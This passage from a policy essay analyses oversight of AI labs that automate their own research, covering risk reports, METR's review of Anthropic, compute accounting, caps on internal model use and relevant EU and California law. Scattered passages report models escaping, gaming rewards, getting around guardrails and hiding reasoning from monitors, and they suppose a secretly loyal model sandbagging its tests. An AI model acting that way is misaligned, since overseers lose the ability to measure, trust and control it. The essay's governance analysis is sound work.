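Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had other problems besides the weak staff survey. METR concluded that the report's evidence as a whole did not adequately support Anthropic's low estimate of the risk, and would probably have rejected that estimate if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the estimate because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (the strongest model the report covered) and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up a lot before AI could do all of it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

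The August report was more informative. It disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it never intended to release. A system card would therefore never have covered it, which supports Charnock and colleagues' case for separate reports. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

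In the private version of the August report, Anthropic was less confident than in the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose own calculation gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

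Anthropic's public sentence is hard to call false, because it was consistent with the company's best estimate. But it left out the uncertainty, which readers needed because an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error gives almost no indication of whether the true value is above or below 2. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. When a company sets the threshold, measures itself against it and words the result, it should at least publish the estimate and its range.

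Public information did not keep even specialists up to date. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that in late September Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the speed-up only as "at least" 1.5 times. Six weeks later, METR estimated it at about 2 times.

The August report is less informative about power grabs. One of the eight claims in its misalignment section is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and a secret loyalty would most naturally fall under that claim. METR staff reviewed the section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the argument but not search the training data. Anthropic also included a review by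 Claude, which offers little assurance if the worry is that Claude has a hidden loyalty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can request an outside review of these reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A reader without access to the company can only check a published report for contradictions, compare it with the public models and wait for a leak. METR's acceleration assessment is the most in-depth examination of one company's research that outsiders have published.

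Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which non-public facts it could publish.

Anthropic told METR that it redacted so much of the key evidence because the details could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Without that right, readers would have thought the published charts were the whole case.

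Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This defence is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace would be very valuable to a rival. But most research methods lose their value within a year or two as competitors find them independently, so Anthropic could agree in advance on a date for publishing what it has held back. Both METR and its readers would then know that somebody would eventually check METR's judgement.

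METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That decision is harder to explain by trade secrets. Computing power is one of the three things Anthropic proposes to measure in public, and it says outside evaluators will monitor such figures. As long as the company can withdraw such a check, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of the split.

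The terms of an outside review are a poor guide to how much the public learns from it. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review of the misalignment section, yet it redacted nothing, Jurkovic and colleagues report. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to the evaluators' conclusions. How much companies disclose may depend on the subject. They can describe how they supervise agents without giving competitors much help, but evidence on acceleration is largely about what makes research fast. If so, outside reviews will tend to leave the public worst informed about hidden acceleration.

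Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Cotra argues that most of companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and collecting evidence that others can interpret for themselves. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators and spot one who has been too friendly. Cotra said METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close to this standard. The acceleration assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, falls well short of it, though not by METR's choice.

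### Evaluators who stay

An eleven-week assessment can miss what happens during the rest of the year. In their paper on automated AI research, Chan, Winter and colleagues propose resident supervisors, who would be based at the companies and follow the work as it happens. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar suggestion in September 2026, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

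A resident inspector can learn things that a visiting inspector would have to know to ask about. For example, someone who attends the weekly meetings may hear that a project has moved to a separate cluster, or notice that the monitoring team has lost two people. Resident inspectors could also report within days, which would largely solve the problem of delay.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges counts as a payment worth millions of dollars. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges adds that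 METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, also notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence.

METR's conduct is evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. It said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold. A captured evaluator would have been reluctant to publish either finding. METR also disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

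The points about power and numbers are stronger. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. The acceleration assessment took roughly half a person-year of work to address a single question, with the company's cooperation. A team that size could not also watch thousands of employees for a plot. Resident supervisors would need many more people, a legal right to stay and the power to open logs without asking the executives those logs might incriminate. Supervisors who stay long enough to share offices and friends with the staff may also stop asking awkward questions.

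### Counting the chips

Chips are easier to count than ideas. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to account for all of a company's computing power, mainly to verify an agreed slowdown:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the responsible person or account, the type of chip and the hours used. Each research job carries a pointer to the agent that started it and to any agents it starts.
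2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.
4. Every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, its methods and an estimate of the error.
5. An outside auditor verifies the result.

In one of their examples, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing power, serving customers 19% and other research 4%. A rise in the capabilities share over a few months would be a fairly direct sign that a company was devoting more of its computing power to building its next models. The share would not reveal a better method that gets more out of the same chips, so an outsider would still need ability scores to detect most of the acceleration METR found.

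Dean and Larsen concede that a company with a strong reason to cheat could defeat the basic version, but think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough for measuring acceleration, but the error is far too large for detecting power grabs. If the 6% refers to all computing power, a company with a million chips could leave 60,000 unaccounted for, and the private copy that the chief executive ordered in the earlier example needed only 2,000.

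Random checks could find a project of that size. Dean and Larsen want each report to describe around 30 projects other than capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their computing power. At the same company, such projects would use 40,000 chips in total. If an executive disguised the 2,000-chip project as a safety test, it would account for 5% of those chips and have about a 79% chance of being among the 30. It would be easier to hide as capabilities research, which the published sample leaves out. An auditor could sample capabilities research confidentially, but the project would use only about 0.3% of the 640,000 chips involved, so the auditor would need nearly 1,000 random picks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking that many might be feasible if AI read the descriptions.

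### Whistleblowers and subpoenas

Outsiders can't tell from chip-hours what anyone intends, so they mostly depend on insiders to tell them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how staff can report concerns, and cite OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns as proof that companies can disclose this safely. But an internal channel is little use to an employee whose concern is about the person who receives the reports, so whistleblowers also need a regulator or legislator to go to. As AI takes over the work, fewer employees are left to blow the whistle, and a resident supervisor could partly fill that role.

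A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, can force a company to disclose what it wouldn't share voluntarily. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows about its acceleration. The redactions make this an unusually easy case, because METR has said publicly that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns. A subpoena is much less useful against a secret plot, because legislators have to suspect something before they can ask for it, lawyers can contest the request for months, and the plotters may not have kept records.

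### What a determined deceiver could still hide

The simplest way to evade this accounting is to use somebody else's chips, and Dean and Larsen list outside computing power among the evasions that worry them most. If an executive moved a copy of the weights to a rented data centre, the company's own figures would still be accurate, and the theft of the weights would be the only event left to detect. Transcripts also have gaps, because some traffic runs under an agreement to retain no data. For that traffic, the log would show the account and the amount of text, but not the text itself.

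A report can also be wrong even if everyone who signed it was honest. Suppose a secretly loyal model deliberately does badly in tests of its hacking ability. The staff would record the low score in good faith, the auditor would confirm that they copied it correctly, and the public would read that the model posed little danger. Running the tests again would not help if the model recognised them. Someone would have to inspect its training data and internals, and METR had neither the models nor a mandate to do that. Dean and Larsen similarly warn that people inside a company could conspire without its leaders knowing, though they expect executives to look harder for such conspiracies if they are liable for the figures the company publishes.

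Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published statement stays on record and regulators can later use it against the company. That is probably true of a business that expects to deal with the same regulators in five years, but the argument is much weaker for a small group that expects to control the state by then.

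## Caps on access, tasks, quantity and time

A company could log every session, publish an accurate report each quarter and still automate its research as fast as it liked. Logs and reports give other people grounds to object, but only a cap requires the company to limit its use of its models. A cap is enforceable only if people outside the project can measure what it limits.

### What a cap can limit

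The numbers in these sample rules are only illustrations.

| What the cap limits | Sample rule | Unit | Easiest way to comply in form only | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Only 200 named employees may use the model | Accounts | An account holder passes on colleagues' requests | A training run fails at night and nobody on the list can fix it |
| Tasks | The model may not do AI R&D | Sessions or chip-hours, sorted by purpose | Staff label research as maintenance or safety testing | Safety research that also makes models more capable |
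| Quantity | Running the model may take at most 5% of the company's chips | Chip-hours, or copies running at once | The company trains a smaller model to do nearly the same work | A monitor has to read everything another model does |
| Time | The company must release the model or switch it off within 90 days | Days since staff first used it | The company retrains the model slightly and restarts the clock | Testers find a serious fault on day 89 |
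| Capability | No model may pass a set score until the company shows adequate safeguards | A benchmark index, or a measure of how well the model predicts text | The company trains the model to score badly | Researchers need a stronger model to learn whether the safeguards work on it |

Capping the number of people who can use a model does little to slow research, because one account can start thousands of agents. It also means fewer people have access to the model, which affects the risk of a power grab.

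A cap on tasks has to distinguish using a model to do research from studying the model itself. When a training run goes wrong, engineers have to run the half-trained model to see what it does. Reinforcement learning consists of letting the model attempt tasks over and over. A rule that treated all this as use would ban training. A more workable rule would let engineers question the new model about a task it failed, but require them to use an older model to read the training logs and write the fix. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a new model grading its own practice answers.

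Caps on quantity weaken with time. The number of copies is a poor measure because one copy can handle many conversations at once. Chip-hours are a better measure, but each software improvement gets more work out of a chip-hour, so somebody has to keep lowering the limit. Limits on training compute have the same problem. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less. A limit of 10^26 operations per training run would not have stopped these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

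A cap on time has to define what counts as one model, which is difficult because companies produce many snapshots from the same underlying model. The time limit could run from the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. All later snapshots share that stage, so further training wouldn't restart the limit.

### How deep a cap has to cut

Cotra's model of research at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a cap on AI labour would slow progress. Suppose again that compute multipliers, the improvements in method, supplied half of the company's progress before AI began to help. If L is the labour uplift, the overall speed is:

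speed = 1 + 0.5 × (√L − 1)

A speed of 1 is the old pace. An uplift of 9 gives a speed of 2, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The table shows how the speed changes if a cap reduces that uplift.

| Uplift that remains | Cut in uplift | Overall speed | Time for the progress that now takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 8.1 | 10% | 1.92 | 12.5 months |
| 4.5 | 50% | 1.56 | 15.4 months |
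| 4 | 56% | 1.5 | 16 months |
| 2.25 | 75% | 1.25 | 19.2 months |
| 1 | 89% | 1.0 | 24 months |

A cap that removes a tenth of the uplift delays a year's progress by about two weeks. To slow the company by a quarter, a cap has to remove more than half of the uplift, and removing all of it only returns the company to its old pace. The effect is limited partly because of the square root, and partly because half of the old progress came from growth in training compute, which a cap on AI labour doesn't affect.

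If experiments depend more on chips than on labour, a cap on labour has even less effect. If labour has a weight of one third instead of one half, a speed of 2 requires an uplift of 27. Halving that uplift then slows the company by 15%, compared with 22% in the table.

The formula leaves out several things, some of which would make a cap even weaker. A company told to halve its AI use would give up the least valuable half, so its uplift would fall by less than half. It could also run more experiments on the chips its AI researchers had been using.

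The formula also omits two effects that would make a cap stronger than the table suggests. A company that has spent a year working at double speed has used up many of its easy ideas, so without AI it would probably fall below its old pace. Slower progress this year also means weaker AIs to do the research next year. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the acceleration keeps compounding and leads to superintelligence within a year. A cap that prevented this compounding would be much more useful than one that only stretched 12 months into 16.

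### Research with released models only

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal R&D. This is a cap on tasks that ends for each model on the day it is released. Brinton mainly argues that if there is going to be an intelligence explosion, people outside the companies should at least be able to watch it, and that the lag between internal use and release makes this harder. Brinton also thinks the lag unnecessarily intensifies the AI arms race.

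A major attraction is simplicity. Anyone can check which models are on sale, so there is no need to agree on a dangerous level of ability or measure it. But checking which model wrote a given piece of research code would still require the company's logs.

Brinton concedes that the rule would not be enough by itself to pace AI development, and the formula suggests that it would slow Anthropic only slightly. Staff would have to work with models about nine weeks older than the ones they use now. If their uplift rose from 4 to 9 over the past year, this would reduce it to about 7.8 and their overall speed from 2 to 1.9. The rule would slow them substantially only if uplift were growing much faster. If it doubled every nine weeks, for example, their speed would drop to 1.56.

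The effect would be larger for models that a company holds back longer. Anthropic could not have used Claude Mythos for research during the four months it kept the model from general release. It could never have used Model 2, which it did not intend to release.

Such cases may become more common. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. If the companies did stop, the gap between internal and public models could grow without limit, and Brinton's modest rule would become a ban on doing research with any new model. The rule is therefore most useful as a precaution in case companies stop selling their best models.

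The rule would need a careful definition of "released". A company could otherwise comply by putting a model on sale at a price nobody would pay, or by allowing each customer ten questions a day. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour keeping frontier models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for science or business. The definition would have to settle whether that counts, since the public would see something of what the model can do but nobody outside could test it freely. A strict version of the rule could require that customers get the same weights as the staff, at a price related to the cost of running them, though staff would still have far more computing power than any customer.

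Brinton's title, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, also makes a safety argument, which is weaker than the argument about visibility. A model might be unsafe to sell because some customer would use it to design a pathogen, yet fairly safe if only a few hundred researchers use it and the company monitors their work. Conversely, a model that is safe for customers when filters are in place may not be safe with access to the code that trains its successor. Releasing a model also doesn't protect against the theft and sabotage that METR warned about.

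### Scaling down or stopping when safety falls behind

A rule based on release doesn't account for how well a company controls its models. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues, makes control the condition instead, urging governments to set concrete safety requirements that companies must meet to continue developing AI, not just to sell it. Its other proposals include limiting how fast capabilities grow, monitoring high-stakes AI R&D experiments with an option to shut them down, and requiring that such research take place in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection.

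In practice, a safety requirement might work like this:

1. A regulator requires a company's monitors to catch 95% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant in its AI agents' work.
2. The company tests a new model and the monitors catch only 85%.
3. The company scales down. It runs fewer copies on research, or takes them off the most sensitive tasks, such as changing the training code.
4. If the monitors still fall short after a month, the research stops until they improve.

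Such a requirement does not limit a company whose safeguards keep up with its models, and it gives companies a strong reason to improve those safeguards. A company would have to scale down drastically to slow research much, since halving the AI uplift slows progress by less than a quarter. But smaller cuts could still reduce the danger. For example, keeping a poorly monitored model from working on training code protects its successors even if research continues at nearly full speed.

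The speed limit could be set in points per year on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so a limit of 15 would return the company roughly to its earlier pace. But METR's estimates from the same index varied so widely that a company accused of doubling its speed could argue, with some justification, that it had barely sped up. The limit would probably work better as a trigger for a closer investigation than as grounds for a fine.

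The option to shut experiments down has to exist before anybody needs it. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a scenario from the paper in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. A regulator who needed two months to draft an order and find out which data centres it covered would act too late. Preparing means keeping a list of large experiments, deciding who may stop them, and rehearsing a stop so that a real one doesn't destroy a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

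There is some evidence that a company can pause work on its strongest models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused both training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped. OpenAI did so voluntarily, whereas Chan and colleagues want standards that a company would have to meet even if its executives preferred to continue.

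### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To test it, the developer takes text the model has never seen and records the probability p the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

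Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text well, or equivalently to compress it well, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

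If the figures are natural logarithms per token, as they usually are, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

A week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles: the limits should evolve, and a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

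Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes, who writes about online learning and technology, dismisses their proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate today, since the proposal doesn't yet hold anyone to a limit, but it is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that rises over time can still constrain companies until it rises.

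A company couldn't escape a perplexity limit by keeping a model internal, because a model has the same perplexity whether or not the public can use it. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's published curve already includes an unreleased model from November. A developer can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and therefore before staff have a model that can do much research.

However, a perplexity limit would restrict which models a company may build, not how it uses them. Three executives could run a million guardrail-free copies of a model below the threshold without breaking any rule. Perplexity limits might therefore slow acceleration, but they would protect against a covert power grab only indirectly, by limiting how strong the plotters' model can be.

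Perplexity does have one clear advantage over training compute, which is that it falls when pretraining methods improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus pointed out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit misses those efficiency gains, as McCandlish's figures for Claude show. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Mowshowitz collected both comments in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

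### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures:

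| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is about nine months of progress even at Anthropic's recent pace. A cap at 0.90 would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower than o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's curve that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. If so, a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost everything OpenAI achieved in those years.

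Kaplan also warns that a company can shift the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives an extreme example of cheating. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing one a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. An evaluator would notice that trick at once, but a company might find a subtler one.

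The remaining drawback is that if a cap blocked progress in pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In support of this concern, Mills reports that as models become more capable, reinforcement learning makes them better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score.

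Ivanov, working at the AI safety group Aether, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap, using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each underlying base model on the same text, then fitted a line that predicted the finished model's score on the Epoch index from that perplexity and the model's release date. With perplexity held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

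If the same fraction applied to Anthropic, freezing perplexity would cut its pace from 29 points a year to about 15, roughly its pace before the acceleration. In Cotra's model, a cap on AI labour would have to remove the whole uplift to slow progress as much. But Ivanov presents the effect of freezing perplexity as the most a cap could do, and doubts that the result transfers neatly to the leading companies, especially once a cap has made post-training one of the few remaining ways to improve a model.

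Kaplan's first objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because OpenAI's own models support it. It is a good reason not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. Their disagreement is mostly about which ones. Kaplan would track a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring hidden acceleration, but METR's wide range for Anthropic shows that it is hard to estimate precisely.

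The public has already learned from the exchange about models that Anthropic has not released. The company's charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells. Outsiders learned this within about a month, much sooner than they learned of the earlier acceleration.

### What caps would cost safety research

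Safety researchers use AI labour too, so a careless cap would slow them along with everyone else. Under OpenAI's proposal, the limits rise as people get better at monitoring models, so a cap that slowed monitoring research would also keep the limits from rising.

Exempting safety work solves that problem but gives every team a reason to call its project safety research. Dean and Larsen's accounting rule closes this loophole by counting work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. But that would deny the exemption to valuable safety research, such as work on making models follow instructions more reliably, because it also makes them better products. It might be fairer to give safety projects a separate budget with a fixed number of chip-hours, and have people from outside the company approve the doubtful projects and check a random sample afterwards.

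If the exemption for safety teams were well policed, a cap could shift the balance towards safety. Suppose it cut the uplift of capabilities teams from 9 to 2.25 and left safety teams at 9. If the square root applies to both kinds of research, capabilities teams would find new methods at half their present rate, while safety teams would keep theirs.

Some dangers appear only in the strongest models. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a cover story. Researchers restricted to older models might never have seen this. Caps on people, tasks, quantity and time can all allow safety teams to study the strongest models. A cap on capability rules out such studies because it forbids building the models. Its supporters have to accept knowing less about the next generation of models in return for not yet having to control them.

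### Rivals and China

If only one company accepts a cap, it will fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies aren't put at a disadvantage.

The size of the loss depends on how strict the cap is. Suppose a company has a six-month lead at today's pace, which is twice the old pace, and its rival keeps working at that speed. The lead is worth twelve months of progress at the old pace.

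| Cap on the leading company | Its speed | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Released models only, with a nine-week lag | 1.9 | 10 years |
| AI uplift cut to 4 | 1.5 | 2 years |
| AI uplift cut to 2.25 | 1.25 | 16 months |

Brinton argues that the rule about released models would not badly hurt the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China. The table makes the second claim plausible, but only because the rule slows research so little. Brinton's argument also leaves out that the rule encourages American companies to sell their best models sooner, and Chinese companies could then study those models' answers and train on them. Earlier sales could partly offset the effect of slower research on revenue.

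Stricter caps depend on rivals taking part. Chan and colleagues therefore call for international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind, and for governments to develop tools in advance to verify them. Some caps would be easier to verify than others. Inspectors can count chips in a foreign data centre, but they need access to the logs to find out what the chips are doing. To check a perplexity limit, they would have to run the model themselves or trust the developer's figure.

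The objection about China is therefore strong against a deep cap that only American companies accept, but weak against Brinton's rule and against building the option to pause, which has almost no downside until somebody uses it. The objection is also weaker if the leading company can't protect its models, since a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of the lead without doing the research.

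### The pressure to release too early

Brinton's rule would give executives another reason to rush testing, because a company that needed another month to test a model would have to spend that month doing research with an older one. A cap on time would create the same pressure as the deadline approached. Multiple employees told Mills that executives have lost touch with how severe the safety risks are, and researchers fear that those executives will put profits ahead of safety.

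Under Brinton's principle, a company may not use a model for research if the model isn't safe for the public, so it should gain nothing by holding an unsafe model back. Anthropic has publicly accepted part of this reasoning, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But the principle works only if someone other than the company decides whether the model is fit for release. Otherwise, the company can give its researchers access by declaring the model safe for the public.

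A time limit should also let the company switch the model off instead of releasing it, and let testers pause the limit when they find a serious fault. For models that are good at hacking, general release may be the wrong condition, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos through Project Glasswing suggests. A looser version of Brinton's rule could permit research with a model once independent evaluators and several competing companies have full access to it. People outside the company would then know what its researchers were using, and the company wouldn't have to release a dangerous model to the public.

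## What laws and company policies already require

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois caps a company's use of its own models. The laws require companies to assess certain risks and report some of what they find. A few legal phrases determine whether the laws apply to a model that its developer never releases.

### Placing on the market, putting into service and internal use

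The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) differ in how they treat a model that a California company trains and only its own staff ever use.

| Phrase | Meaning in the law | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market (EU) | Supplying an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU for the first time, as part of a business | Not on an ordinary reading, because the company supplies it to nobody |
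| Putting into service (EU) | Supplying an AI system for its first use in the EU, either to somebody else or for the company's own use | Yes, if staff in the EU use a system built on it |
| Deploying (California) | Making a frontier model available to a third party | No |
| Internal use (California) | The statute doesn't define it | Yes |

California's law therefore covers the model only because legislators mentioned internal use separately. The EU's AI Act is more complicated because it distinguishes models from systems. A system, such as a coding agent, is a model plus the software that makes it usable. A company can put a system into service for its own use, but the duties that matter most here, such as assessing large-scale "systemic" risks, apply to general-purpose models.

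### The dispute over the EU AI Act

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, and identifies four ways in which it might cover an internal system. For the Californian company, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Own use.** Staff in a Dublin office use a coding agent built on the model, so the company has put a system into service in the EU.
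2. **Market supply.** The company supplies the system commercially to a separate subsidiary in the EU.
3. **A European user.** The Act applies to organisations in the EU that use AI in their work, so it could apply to the Dublin office directly.
4. **Output.** The Act can apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use what its system produces, such as code in a product sold in France.

The own-use route is the simplest because the Act explicitly mentions own use. The output route doesn't require a company to have a European office, but taken literally it would cover almost any foreign company whose AI-written code reaches a European customer. The Act's preamble gives a narrower example, in which a European firm hires a foreign contractor to run a system that the Act would treat as high-risk.

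According to the preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper (2026) likewise conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that building a model into a system triggers the duties on models. The preamble also lists models that train other models among the systemic risks, and most of that training happens inside AI companies.

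Pistillo examines two exemptions a company could rely on. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company has specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This is a weak defence for a general-purpose model that also writes product code or reviews the company's security. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone sells it or puts it into service. This covers work on the next model, but the older model doing that work is already in service, and the dispute is over whether the exemption covers it too.

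A better objection comes from the preamble, which says that the duties on models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that research on a future model isn't essential to anything it sells today, and a regulator could answer that the future model is the next product. Neither side can easily dismiss the preamble as non-binding, because the exception is in the same paragraph as the rule that brings internal models into the Act.

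The Act therefore probably covers a research model that European staff use every day, though a court could disagree. A guardrail-free copy that three executives use in California would be much harder to bring under the Act. If they used the copy against European voters, that would affect people's rights, and the output route might apply, but regulators would first have to find out about the use.

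### What the EU's code of practice adds

Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, signatories should tell the AI Office how they have used a model and expect it to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Honest answers would reveal a good deal about AI R&D automation, which the code also lists as a source of systemic risk, as Pistillo notes.

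The answer belongs in a Model Report, which Kwon and Casper explain is due when a company places a model on the market. For internal systems, the main document is a general safety framework. The AI Office might therefore never receive a report on Anthropic's Model 2, which the company didn't intend to release. It would learn about the internal use of other models only months after that use began.

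The code has some force before release. Signatories have to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and they agree to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable and which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

### What SB 53 asks of companies in California

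SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
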